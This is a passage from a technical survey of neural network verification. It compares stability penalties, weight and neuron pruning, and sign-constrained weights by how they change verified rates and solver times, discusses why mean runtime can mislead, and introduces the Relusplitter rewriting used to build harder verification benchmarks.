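The RS loss made solving 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, solving was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster, and accuracy fell much more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

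These factors cover only the search. Before searching, the verifier computes bounds and builds the mixed-integer program, and on these networks that step often took longer than the search. With it included, the speedup falls to between 2.4 and 3 times on MNIST, and to 1.3 and 2.6 times on CIFAR-10. On the other hand, a check that times out counts as 120 seconds, however long it would have taken. This understates the times more for the control networks, which timed out more often.

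A heavier penalty gives a larger speedup. In a separate series of experiments on MNIST at ε = 0.1, Xiao and colleagues varied only the weight on the RS loss. At the heaviest setting they describe, the network had 16% as many unstable neurons as the one trained without the loss. Verification was 65 times faster, and clean accuracy was one percentage point lower.

### A verified rate that nearly tripled

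On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where each pixel may change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps, the RS loss raised the verified rate from 7.09% to 20.27%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack from 31.28% to 26.78%.

The increase in the proved share does not establish that the RS loss made the network more robust. The control network's true satisfaction rate is between 7.09%, the share the verifier proved, and 31.28%, the share on which the attack failed. For the +RS network, the verifier proved 20.27% and the attack failed on 26.78%, but the verifier also found counterexamples that lower the upper bound to 22.74%. The RS loss may therefore have raised the true rate by as much as 15.7 points or lowered it by as much as 11.

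The true rate may have fallen with +RS. On the +RS network, the attack's estimate was between 4 and 6.5 points above the true rate. If its estimate for the control network was too high by a similar amount, the control network's true rate was around 25% to 27%, which is higher than the +RS network's true rate could be. This is a guess, since an attack can be much weaker against one network than another.

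The verifier certainly decided more images on the +RS network, where it left 2.5% undecided, compared with 26.4% on the control network. In V = S × p, p is the share of true cases that the verifier proved in time. This share was at least 89% with the RS loss but could have been as low as 23% without it. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to faster verification.

The same holds for the other four settings, where the range for the +RS network lies entirely inside the range for the control network. The RS loss therefore raised the verified rate in all five settings, but none of the results shows that the property held more often. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the true rate can have risen by at most 2.8 points, and it may have dropped slightly.

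Much of the accuracy loss at 8/255 was also avoidable. Xiao and colleagues trained another network with the RS loss computed from plain interval arithmetic instead of the refined bounds. It had 278 unstable neurons and a clean accuracy of 46.19%, and the verifier proved it robust on 18.90% of inputs. It achieved about nine tenths of the verified gain with less than half of the accuracy loss. The true share of inputs on which it is robust lies between 18.90% and 26.07%, so it may be more robust than the network with the higher verified rate.

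### Other verifiers and other ways to stabilise neurons

One might worry that these speedups are peculiar to mixed-integer solvers. Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Verification*, tested the idea on three verifiers that had done well in the 2022 competition: α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum. They compared three ways to stabilise neurons:

- The RS loss.
- Bias shaping, which finds neurons that are nearly stable and shifts their constant terms until the nearer bound reaches zero.
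- Stable pruning, which finds neurons whose upper bound is only just above zero and sets their weights and constant to zero. Training then continues, so that the other neurons can compensate.

Each method needs an estimate of the bounds during training. Xu and colleagues tried six ways to estimate them, from recording the values on training images to using the linear relaxations that verifiers use, and tested all 18 combinations of method and estimate. They trained every network five times and gave the verifiers 300 seconds per problem.

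On the 2022 competition's benchmarks, the verifiers had solved 89% of the instances within 30 seconds, nearly all of them by a coarse relaxation or a quick attack, so these instances were of little use for testing branching. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for the value of ε at which about as many properties were verified as violated, and used five values around it.

When no loss of accuracy was allowed, the RS loss did best. It raised the share of stable neurons by more than 26 percentage points on an MNIST network with two hidden layers, and by 55 points on one with six. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where most neurons were already stable, stable pruning did best but gained very little. Across the verifiers and networks, stabilisation raised the number of solved problems by up to 5.92 times with no loss of accuracy.

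"Solved" here means either proved or refuted. The count is a fair measure of how much work the verifier completes, but it doesn't distinguish extra proofs from extra refutations. A stabilised network would also score well if counterexamples were easier to find.

The timing results have a different complication, because they leave out problems that the verifier failed to solve. A network on which the verifier solves more of the hard problems can therefore look slower. The MN-BaB comparison on the two-layer network mostly avoids this, because MN-BaB solved all 50 problems even without stabilisation, so both averages cover the full set. The RS loss made MN-BaB 14 times faster on this network without reducing accuracy, and more than 30 times faster when accuracy fell by about one point.

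Training time usually rose only slightly, but training with the RS loss and the most precise bounds took more than five times as long as ordinary training. The bound estimates that needed less computation gave the best results.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out that training for stability and replacing neurons with linear ones don't help someone who has a finished network and wants a proof about that same network. It proposes a verifier that uses stability in the original network by looking for neurons that become stable within a branch of the search.

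### Larger networks and larger regions

Liu and colleagues tested neuron behavior consistency, the penalty that compares a layer's pre-activations at a training input with those at a nearby adversarial input. They used a single random seed and three convolutional networks, ranging from about 0.17 million to 2.5 million weights, for each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the penalty with the RS loss, standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and adversarial images. To verify the networks, they ran α,β-CROWN for up to 120 seconds on each of 1,000 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and up to 180 seconds on each of 200 images for CIFAR-10.

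The clearest results come from the largest MNIST network. Liu and colleagues trained it for ε = 0.3 and checked it at several smaller values too. At ε = 0.2 they found:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stable neurons | Verified rate | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.1% | 96.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% | 111.8 s |
| Standard adversarial | 99.3% | 95.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 113.0 s |
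| RS loss | 99.3% | 96.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 113.1 s |
| Consistency | 99.0% | 96.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 68.4 s |
| TRADES and consistency | 99.0% | 95.9% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 69.9 s |
| Standard adversarial and consistency | 98.9% | 95.9% | 80.6% | 83.4% | 25.0 s |
| RS loss and consistency | 98.8% | 95.7% | 78.9% | 88.5% | 15.8 s |

All seven networks resist the attack about equally well, yet their verified rates run from 0.2% to 88.5%. All seven are probably robust on most images, but the verifier can prove it for only some of those images. If so, nearly all of the difference in verified rate comes from how hard the networks are to check. It is possible, but far less plausible, that the networks in the first three rows have a true satisfaction rate of a few percent and that the attack missed nearly all the counterexamples.

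The RS loss did badly here on its own. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on bounds that shift when ε changes. The vanishing gradient described earlier may also contribute, because this network has six hidden layers and interval bounds over a box of radius 0.3 become very wide by the later layers. The consistency penalty computes no bounds, so it avoids both problems.

The consistency penalty lowers clean accuracy slightly on MNIST and considerably on CIFAR-10. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network, trained for ε = 8/255, clean accuracy was 51.8% with the consistency penalty, 56.0% with the RS loss, and at least 59.2% with adversarial training. At that ε, the consistency penalty gave a higher verified rate than the RS loss (7.5% versus 1.0%) but lower accuracy under attack (25.3% versus 32.9%). Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result showed the same pattern, with more inputs verified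 on a network that resisted fewer attacks.

Because the accuracies differed so much, Liu and colleagues also compared the methods at similar clean accuracy. They trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, fine-tuned it with each method until its clean accuracy fell within a set range, and ran verification at ε = 2/255. On the smaller networks, the consistency penalty lost most of its advantage over the RS loss. The verified rates were 46.0% with the consistency penalty and 44.5% with the RS loss on the smallest network, a difference of three images, and 45.5% and 41.5% on the middle one. On the largest network, the consistency penalty still had a large advantage, with a verified rate of 25.6% against 2.5%, at clean accuracies of 77.0% and 78.0%. Its accuracy under attack was also higher on that network, at 66.7% against 61.2%, so part of the gain may come from greater robustness rather than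 easier verification.

Having a larger share of stable neurons did not always lead to more proofs. On the middle Fashion-MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the consistency penalty left 57.4% of neurons stable, and the verifier proved 17.4% of the properties. With the RS loss, only 12.6% of neurons were stable, but the verifier proved 30.0%. Accuracy under attack was almost the same, at 59.5% with the consistency penalty and 58.9% with the RS loss. Margins or tighter bounds could explain the extra proofs, but Liu and colleagues measured neither. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that some of their checks took a long time despite having few unstable neurons.

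There is also a point at which more stability stops paying. Liu and colleagues varied the strength β of the penalty on the smallest CIFAR-10 network, with 50 checks at each setting:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Stable neurons | Verified rate | Mean time, all checks | Mean time, proofs and timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 44.4 s | 180 s |
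| 1 | 72.2% | 49.1% | 42.1% | 22% | 45.4 s | 96.1 s |
| 3 | 70.0% | 53.2% | 60.9% | 34% | 39.9 s | 71.0 s |
| 6 | 67.1% | 52.5% | 71.8% | 32% | 23.7 s | 42.9 s |
| 9 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 74.3% | 32% | 19.4 s | 34.4 s |

The first increases in β raise both the verified rate and accuracy under attack, so the penalty also works as robustness training. From β = 3 to β = 9, the checks become about twice as fast, but the verified rate does not rise and clean accuracy drops by another four points. The times at β = 9 imply that at most about 8% of the checks were still undecided, so faster proofs could add little to the verified rate.

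### Why mean runtime misleads

Liu and colleagues report one exception to their speedups. On the largest MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the mean time was 107.7 seconds with the consistency penalty and 106.6 seconds with standard adversarial training. The verifier proved no properties on either network. It was slightly faster on the adversarially trained one because it refuted more properties there, and a refutation usually takes only a short attack.

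That difference is tiny, but the effect behind it can be large. The mean time over all checks is

$$\bar t = V\,t_V + R\,t_R + U\,L,$$

where V, R and U are the shares of verified, violated and undecided checks, t_V and t_R are the mean times for a proof and a refutation, and L is the time limit. Since t_R is usually small, a network can reach a low mean time by being easy to break.

The smallest CIFAR-10 network from the comparison at similar accuracy shows how far this can go:

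| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified rate | Mean time, all checks | Mean time, proofs and timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 77.6% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 49.6 s | 178.4 s |
| RS loss | 75.0% | 26.4% | 1.5% | 49.9 s | 171.9 s |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 56.1% | 33.0% | 54.4 s | 87.0 s |

The network with no robustness training had the lowest mean time over all checks, but the verifier proved only one of 200 properties on it. It proved 66 of 200 on the network with the highest mean time.

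The middle Fashion-MNIST network at ε = 0.3 is an even more extreme case. With standard adversarial training, its checks took 10.4 seconds on average and the verifier proved nothing. Each undecided check takes 120 seconds, so at most 8.7% of the checks were undecided, and the verifier must have found counterexamples for at least 91%.

A stability penalty can also shorten verification time without making a network easier to verify. When Liu and colleagues added the consistency penalty to TRADES on that network, the share of stable neurons rose from 1.9% to 50.9% and the mean time fell from 49.5 to 19.8 seconds. But the verified rate went from 0.2% to 0.1%, and accuracy under attack fell from 51.1% to 19.6%. The time fell because the network had become much easier to attack successfully.

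Leaving out the refuted checks, as in the last column of the table, removes this effect, but the measure is still imperfect. The average covers a different set of inputs for each network, and it equals the time limit whenever every remaining check times out. On the largest MNIST network at ε = 0.3, it was 120.0 seconds for all four basic training methods, although 52.5% of neurons were stable with the consistency penalty and almost none with the others. It is safest to report the share of checks with each of the three outcomes alongside the time for proofs alone.

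### Solve times without an early exit

Tsay's experiments avoid the problem of quick refutations because the solver looks for a network's exact minimum and can't stop at one bad point. The networks have at most 250 hidden neurons.

The results below are for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, trained to imitate a two-input test function called Peaks. Every penalty has a nominal weight of 0.0001. The last column compares each network's test error with that of a network trained without a penalty, averaged over Peaks and two other functions.

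| Penalty | Unstable neurons, out of 125 | Solve time | Relative test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124.9 | over 1,800 s | 1.00 |
| RS loss | 123.3 | over 1,800 s | 1.01 |
| Distance to stability | 92.7 | 4.11 s | 0.80 |
| Mean bound width | 91.6 | 2.11 s | 0.78 |
| Relaxation gap | 124.9 | 70.36 s | 0.90 |
| Bound width and relaxation gap | 90.3 | 0.60 s | 0.89 |
| L1 | 100.8 | 90.61 s | 32.86 |
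| L2 | 79.0 | 0.89 s | 12.09 |

The combined penalty made solving at least 3,000 times faster, while test error fell slightly. Tsay does not claim that such penalties improve accuracy in general, and stronger ones reduced it. With a weight of 0.01, the width penalty cut the solve time to 0.03 seconds but multiplied the test error by 11.

At a weight of 0.01, the RS loss had almost no effect: 111 neurons were still unstable and the mean solve time was still 1,653 seconds. This may be partly because Tsay averages the loss over all 125 neurons, so each gets a weight of only 0.00008, slightly less than the smallest weight in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. That comparison is rough because the prediction losses also differ. Scaling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Tsay averages the distance penalty in the same way and it worked well.

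Tsay's other test is closer to practical use. A company must decide which of 50 possible facilities to open before it knows the demand, and a network predicts the spread of later costs for each choice. The solver then uses these predictions to pick the best choice. For networks with five hidden layers, the mean solve time over 20 training runs was 702 seconds without a penalty and 0.19 seconds with a width penalty of weight 0.01. With this penalty, the number of unstable neurons fell from 125 to 19, and prediction error fell from 3.06 to 2.86 on Tsay's scale. The distance penalty did about as well, with 30 unstable neurons and a mean solve time of 0.34 seconds.

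Here the solver was about 3,700 times faster with no loss of accuracy, a much better trade-off than in any of the CIFAR-10 results. The networks probably had more neurons than they needed. Tsay found that prediction accuracy was far less sensitive to the penalty's weight with the width and distance penalties than with L1 and L2.

Runtime can mislead here too, for a different reason. Among the facility networks with three hidden layers, those trained with an L1 penalty of weight 0.01 had the fastest solve time, 0.03 seconds. But their prediction error was more than ten times that of the networks without a penalty, because the L1 term had flattened them into nearly constant functions, which are very easy to minimise.

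## Training experiments with sparse and small weights

The control networks in the RS loss experiments were trained with an L1 penalty and two kinds of pruning, which already made them far easier to verify than ordinary adversarially trained networks. Xiao and colleagues added these steps one at a time to an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, which gives a rough idea of what each step contributed.

They first added an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.00002, the largest value that did not hurt test accuracy. Next they set every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. Finally they pruned ReLUs, replacing those that were on for fewer than 10% of the training images with zero and those that were off for fewer than 10% with a copy of their input.

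| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified rate | Unstable neurons | Build time | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| and L1 penalty | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 79.1 s | 22.0 s |
| and small weights pruned | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 19.3 s | 11.7 s |
| and ReLUs pruned | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 9.6 s | 6.4 s |

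The figures for adversarial training alone come from 100 images with a limit of one hour each, while the others come from 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds each. The solve times of 2,970 and 22 seconds are not comparable, because a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds in the first set and 120 in the second. The verified rates are safer to compare. The verifier had thirty times as long per image on the network without the L1 penalty and still proved a far smaller share of cases. With a sample of 100 images, the 19% could be off by perhaps eight points either way.

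Accuracy under attack barely changed, so there is no sign that the property held more often after each step. The extra proofs probably came almost entirely from the networks becoming easier to verify.

The table also helps separate three ways in which sparsity can speed up verification. Pruning small weights left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged, and such tiny weights add little to the width of any bound. Yet build time fell by a factor of four and solve time by nearly half, so the gain must come mostly from smaller linear programs. Pruning ReLUs cut both the number of unstable neurons and the solve time by 45%. The L1 penalty mixes the effects because it both makes the constraints sparser and narrows the bounds. With it, the number of unstable neurons fell by two thirds.

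### When a weight penalty is too strong

Xiao and colleagues chose their L1 coefficient to protect accuracy. Tsay instead tried several strengths of L1 and L2 penalty (L2 is also called weight decay), and stronger penalties often made the networks harder to optimise over. These are the results for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons, trained to approximate the Himmelblau function, a standard test function with two inputs. The errors are averages over this function and two others.

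| Penalty | Coefficient | Unstable neurons, out of 125 | Solve time | Relative test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 125.0 | over 1,800 s | 1 |
| L1 | 0.0001 | 105.0 | 2.02 s | 33 |
| L1 | 0.001 | 85.2 | 2.9 s | 352 |
| L1 | 0.01 | 125.0 | over 1,800 s | 1,493 |
| L2 | 0.0001 | 70.5 | 0.50 s | 12 |
| L2 | 0.001 | 94.6 | 73.4 s | 97 |
| L2 | 0.01 | 123.8 | 1,650 s | 761 |

With the strongest penalties, nearly every neuron was unstable again, and the solver again ran to or near its time limit. One possible reason is that Tsay's penalties also apply to the neurons' constants. If a neuron's constant shrinks to zero, its bounds can lie on opposite sides of zero no matter how small its weights are.

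Accuracy fell much more here than in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, but Tsay's weakest coefficient was five times theirs. (The comparison is rough because the prediction losses differ.) On the facility problem, the weakest L1 penalty lowered the prediction error by 3% to 6%. So weight decay can help verification, but raising the coefficient to speed up proofs may instead slow them down and make the network useless.

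### Removing weights or removing neurons

Pruning can delete single weights, which leaves zeros scattered through the network, or it can delete whole neurons. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers.

For weight pruning, they trained a network, set its smallest weights to zero, and trained again to recover accuracy. For neuron pruning, they used batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's weighted sum and multiplies it by a learned scale. They trained with an L1 penalty on these scales, deleted the neurons with the smallest scales, and trained again. They then merged each batch normalization step into the layer before it, since some verifiers do not accept batch normalization.

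The three verifiers were Marabou, MIPVerify (Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier) and the complete version of ERAN. Each had 600 seconds per problem at ε = 0.1. The results below are for the smaller MNIST network with the heaviest pruning, which removed either 90% of the weights or about 75% of the neurons.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Marabou, of 19 | MIPVerify, of 20 | ERAN, of 20 |
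|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 112 | 52,896 | 98.2% | 32.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight pruning | 112 | 5,290 | 98.2% | 34.6% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Neuron pruning | 27 | 9,624 | 95.1% | 17.0% | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Penalty on scales, nothing deleted | 112 | 52,896 | 96.1% | 20.0% | 0 | 15 | 20 |

The neuron-pruned network has almost twice as many weights as the weight-pruned one, but the verifiers solved many more problems on it. Guidotti and colleagues explain that removing a neuron removes variables and constraints from the problem, while removing scattered weights mostly removes arithmetic. The result for the network with a penalty on the scales supports this. Nobody deleted any of its neurons, but the solver can drop a neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero. In the solver's logs, this network and the neuron-pruned one each had less than a quarter as many integer variables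 as the weight-pruned one.

How many problems ERAN can solve seems to depend on how many neurons remain. With half of its neurons removed, the smaller network kept 97.5% accuracy and ERAN solved 17 of 20 problems. The larger network started with 224 neurons, so removing half left 111, about as many as the smaller one had before pruning, and ERAN solved only one problem on it.

As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, "solved" covers both proofs and counterexamples, so a network could do well just by being easy to break. Guidotti and colleagues partly guarded against this by using only images on which a quick attack succeeded against every version of the network or failed against every version. Accuracy under attack still fell by nearly half on the neuron-pruned MNIST network, so the property would probably hold less often over a whole test set.

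Sparse networks also caused numerical failures. MIPVerify sometimes returned "not a number", and Marabou sometimes stopped immediately and reported that no counterexample existed, which would normally count as a proof. Guidotti and colleagues counted these cases as timeouts. MIPVerify's developers confirmed that the solver had numerical problems with badly scaled matrices.

Tjeng and colleagues had expected the opposite, that zeroing tiny weights would ease numerical problems by narrowing the range of coefficient sizes. When they did this to a robust network they had already trained, test error rose slightly, but fewer checks timed out and the proven upper limit on the error under attack fell considerably. The two findings may be compatible, because ten of the fourteen results that Guidotti and colleagues flagged for failures came from networks with only the penalty on scales, which can leave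 many weights tiny but not exactly zero.

### Weight pruning in a network with few inputs

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) got much better results from weight pruning in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. Their networks classify the operating state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. They pruned these networks by repeatedly setting a share of the smallest weights to zero and retraining, until 80% of the weights were zero.

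On a small grid model with four inputs and three hidden layers of 50 neurons, sparsifying the network lowered test accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8%. A mixed-integer solver then searched for the largest box around a given state in which the classification stays the same. The average solving time fell from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds. For one harder case, the safe region around zero generation and load, it fell from 473 to 2.1 seconds. On a larger grid model with 17 inputs and four layers of 100 neurons, the solver had no answer for the dense network after 50 minutes but took 22 seconds for the sparse one. The sparse network was slightly more accurate, at 99.7% against 99.3%. As in Tsay's experiments, the solver must find an exact optimum, so quick counterexamples cannot explain the speedup.

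Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis attribute the gain to fewer binary variables. This seems to conflict with Guidotti and colleagues, who found that weight pruning leaves most variables in place, but the number of inputs may explain the difference. The first layer of the small grid network has 4 × 50 = 200 weights. If the 80% sparsity applies to each layer, only 40 of these remain, so at least ten of the 50 neurons have no inputs and become constants. A first-layer neuron in an MNIST network starts with 784 inputs and can lose 90% of them and still have about 78.

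### Weights of one sign

Interval arithmetic loses precision when terms would cancel, and cancellation needs weights of opposite signs. Lin, Ivanov and colleagues, in *T4V*, therefore penalised negative weights more than positive ones. They prove that if all the weights within each layer share a sign, interval arithmetic through a stack of linear layers gives the exact range for each output. (The proof leaves out the ReLUs.)

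Their example has two inputs between −0.01 and 0.01, and two hidden values, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 3x₁ + 3x₂. The output is 5h₁ − 3h₂, which simplifies to −4x₁ − 4x₂ and so lies within ±0.08. Interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated and gives ±0.28.

Changing the last weight from −3 to 3 makes the output 14x₁ + 14x₂, whose true range is ±0.28, the same as the interval arithmetic bound. The bound is no narrower than before, and it is now exact only because the function varies more. Robustness checks also reintroduce mixed signs at the end, since they subtract one class's score from another's.

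The training loss is

$$\alpha L_{\text{o}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_i \big(0.9\,\|W_i^-\| + 0.1\,\|W_i^+\|\big),$$

where L_o is the original loss, W⁻ and W⁺ hold the negative and positive weights of layer i, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. After training, the negative weights were all close to zero. But the loss shrinks positive weights too, and Lin and colleagues compared it with training that had no such penalty. Their experiment therefore can't tell the benefit of matching signs from the benefit of smaller weights.

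Each network was trained three times and checked with a branch-and-bound verifier on up to 200 test images, with a limit of 60 seconds for MNIST and 120 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks with two hidden layers, the share of checks that finished within the limit rose to as much as 90%, but accuracy usually fell somewhat. Accuracy fell more with five hidden layers, and results varied more between training runs on the larger networks.

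A finished check could again be a proof or a counterexample, so Lin and colleagues also attacked 1,000 images. When the original loss was the prediction loss alone, the attack failed more often as the sign penalty grew, so additional counterexamples are unlikely to explain the increase in finished checks. When the original loss already rewarded narrow output bounds, the MNIST networks became somewhat less robust as more checks finished.

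### Scattered zeros on a graphics processor

Most of these experiments used solvers that benefit from sparse constraints, but the leading verifiers of 2026 spend much of their time multiplying matrices on a GPU. Ordinary GPU routines multiply every entry of a matrix, including the zeros, so a layer with 90% of its weights at zero takes as long as a full one. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that, for pruned networks in general, scattered zeros rarely make the network run faster on hardware, whereas removing whole channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) does. Halving the number of neurons in two neighbouring layers cuts the multiplications between them to a quarter.

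If this carries over to verifiers, the gain that Xiao and colleagues got from pruning small weights would mostly disappear on a GPU. The gains from narrower bounds and fewer unstable neurons should remain, because both reduce the number of cases to search on any hardware. This is an inference from how GPUs work, not a measurement. A direct test would time a tool such as α,β-CROWN on networks with the same bounds but different numbers of zero weights.

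Li and colleagues' results at least show that pruning can help a GPU-based branch-and-bound verifier. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, several pruning methods raised the verified rate by 12.5% to 24.5%. Li and colleagues expect pruning both to tighten the bounds and to make the networks more robust, so some of the gain may come from greater robustness rather than easier proofs.

Whether scattered zeros save time also depends on the type of software. Guidotti and colleagues also ran ERAN without its solver, so that it only propagated bounds. On the smaller MNIST network, it took 2.12 seconds per problem before pruning, 0.40 seconds after neuron pruning and 0.23 seconds after weight pruning, which leaves scattered zeros.

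### Sparsifying a finished network

Pruning by size ignores what a weight does. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, choose the weights by optimisation instead. They take a trained network and replace its layers one after another, each time solving a linear program for the weights and constants with the smallest total absolute value. The new layer must meet three conditions on a set of validation inputs:

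- Every neuron stays on or off as before.
- The layer's outputs change by no more than a chosen tolerance.
- The network predicts the same class.

A first-layer neuron has 784 weights, but with 200 validation images and a tolerance of zero, there are only 200 conditions to meet. The linear program therefore has an optimal solution with at most 200 nonzero values. The program also minimises the L1 norm of the neuron's weights and constant, which limits how much an attack on the pixels can change the neuron's output. This should make the network more robust as well as easier to verify.

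On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.02, ERAN's verified rate rose from 68.5% to 85.5% for a network with two layers of 50 neurons, from 13.5% to 74.5% for one with five layers of 100, and from 0.5% to 22% for one with eight layers of 200. ERAN ran without a complete search, so these gains could reflect tighter bounds, greater robustness or both. Clean accuracy stayed in the same range. On brain recordings from epilepsy patients, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%, and on heart recordings it rose from 91.5% to 92.0%. The optimisation took between 40 seconds and about ten minutes per MNIST network.

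Baninajjar and colleagues also checked nine pruned versions of a network with seven layers of 200 neurons. Other researchers had made these versions by removing the smallest 10% to 90% of the weights. They were no easier to verify than the original. One reason may be that, by the width rule, the smallest weights contribute least to the width of the bounds.

### Whether the property survives pruning

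Like a stability penalty, pruning changes the network's function, so a property that held before may fail afterwards. Small changes can add up. If a neuron has a thousand inputs close to 1, zeroing a thousand weights of 0.001 lowers its pre-activation by about 1.

Most of the studies checked this only in aggregate. Xiao and colleagues, Guidotti and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues report how many images resist an attack, but that total can stay the same when gains on some images offset losses on others. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis compared the networks' safe regions with the true one. Around zero generation and load, the dense network slightly underestimated the safe region, while the sparse one slightly overestimated it. The sparse network therefore classified some unsafe states as safe, which is the more dangerous error for a grid operator.

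Baninajjar and colleagues made the comparison case by case. They ran Marabou for up to 600 seconds on the network with two layers of 50 neurons, before and after sparsification. There were 1,800 checks, one for each of 200 test images and nine wrong digits:

| Original network | Sparse: verified | Sparse: violated | Sparse: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Violated | 269 | 275 | 261 |
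| Undecided | 927 | 0 | 27 |

Marabou found no case where the property held for the original network but failed for the sparse one. This alone is weak evidence, because Marabou had proved the property for the original network in only 41 cases. Another 954 cases were undecided, so the property could have held for the original network in at most 995. Marabou proved 968 of these for the sparse network and refuted none, so sparsification can have broken the property in at most 27 cases.

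From the same counts, the true satisfaction rate S was at most 55.3% for the original network and at least 68.7% for the sparse one, so sparsification raised it by at least 13 percentage points. No experiment established any rise in S for the RS loss. Easier verification probably also contributed to the increase in verified cases, since the share of undecided checks fell from 53% to 16%. For the larger networks, more than three quarters of the cases reached the time limit, too many for this comparison.

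## Tests that change the difficulty of a proof but not the network's function

After training with a stability penalty or pruning, the verified rate can rise because proofs are easier, because the property holds more often, or both. One way to separate the two effects is to rewrite a network so that more neurons are unstable but every input still gives the same output. The property then holds for the rewritten network exactly when it holds for the original. The verified rate is V = S × p, where S is the share of cases in which the property holds and p is the share of those cases that the verifier proves in time. The rewrite leaves S unchanged, so any change in V must come from p.

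### Turning one stable neuron into two unstable ones

Every number z satisfies

$$z = \text{ReLU}(z-2) - \text{ReLU}(2-z) + 2.$$

If z is above 2, the first ReLU gives z − 2 and the second gives 0. If z is below 2, the first gives 0 and the second gives 2 − z. A neuron whose input z has bounds 1 and 3 is always on, so it outputs z. On the right-hand side, both ReLUs have input bounds of −1 and 1, so two unstable neurons replace one stable neuron.

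The triangle relaxation formula gives each new neuron a maximum error of 0.5. At z = 2 both ReLUs output 0, but a verifier that relaxes them separately allows each one any value from 0 to 0.5. The whole expression can then take any value from 1.5 to 2.5 in the relaxation, although its true value is 2.

This is enough to spoil an easy proof. The stable two-neuron network from the first section was y = ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(2 − x) − 3, with x between −1 and 1, and the property was y ≥ 0.5. Both neurons have bounds of 1 and 3, and the verifier finds y = 1 without splitting. Rewriting both neurons gives

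$$y = \big[\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) + 2\big] + \big[\text{ReLU}(-x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + 2\big] - 3.$$

The terms cancel, but a verifier that relaxes the four ReLUs separately gets an error of up to 0.5 from each bracket, so its lower bound on y drops from 1 to 0. The margin is only 0.5, so the verifier has to split. A single split on the sign of x fixes all four neurons and finishes the proof. In a larger network, hundreds of rewritten neurons can switch at different places, so one split fixes far fewer of them.

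### The Relusplitter tool

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, automated this kind of rewriting in a tool called Relusplitter. They wanted harder test problems for verifiers, because many existing ones had become too easy and most of the rest were out of reach. For a neuron with input z, the tool picks an offset τ between the neuron's bounds, a positive scale s₊ and a negative scale s₋. It then replaces the neuron with three others:

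$$a = \text{ReLU}\big(s_+(z-\tau)\big), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}\big(s_-(z-\tau)\big), \qquad \text{output} = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{a}{s_+} + \frac{b}{s_-} + \tau\right).$$

Unless z = τ, the inputs of a and b have opposite signs, so exactly one of the two is on. Dividing its output by its scale gives z − τ, and adding τ gives z. If z = τ, both are off and the sum is τ, which is again z. The last ReLU then gives ReLU(z), as in the original neuron. The identity above is the case with scales of 1 and −1 and an offset of 2.

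The third neuron sits in an extra layer, which passes the outputs of unmodified neurons through unchanged. In a convolutional network, the same filter acts at many positions in the image, so those positions share one offset. The tool searches for the offset that makes the most positions unstable. The rewriting takes less than five seconds and needs no training data.

In Li and Nguyen's worked example, one of three hidden neurons is stable, with bounds of 3 and 7. An offset of 4.5 replaces it with two unstable neurons, one with bounds of −1.5 and 2.5 and the other with −2.5 and 1.5. This raises the number of unstable neurons from two to four and the worst-case number of on/off patterns from 4 to 16. At most eight of those patterns matter, though, because one of the new neurons is on exactly when the other is off.

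### How much the extra unstable neurons cost

Rewriting also makes a network larger, which could slow a verifier down regardless of stability. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control version of each network with the same number of added neurons, but with two positive scales that sum to 1 and an offset of 0. The output is again unchanged, since ReLU(sz) + ReLU((1 − s)z) = ReLU(z), and the copies of a stable neuron are stable too.

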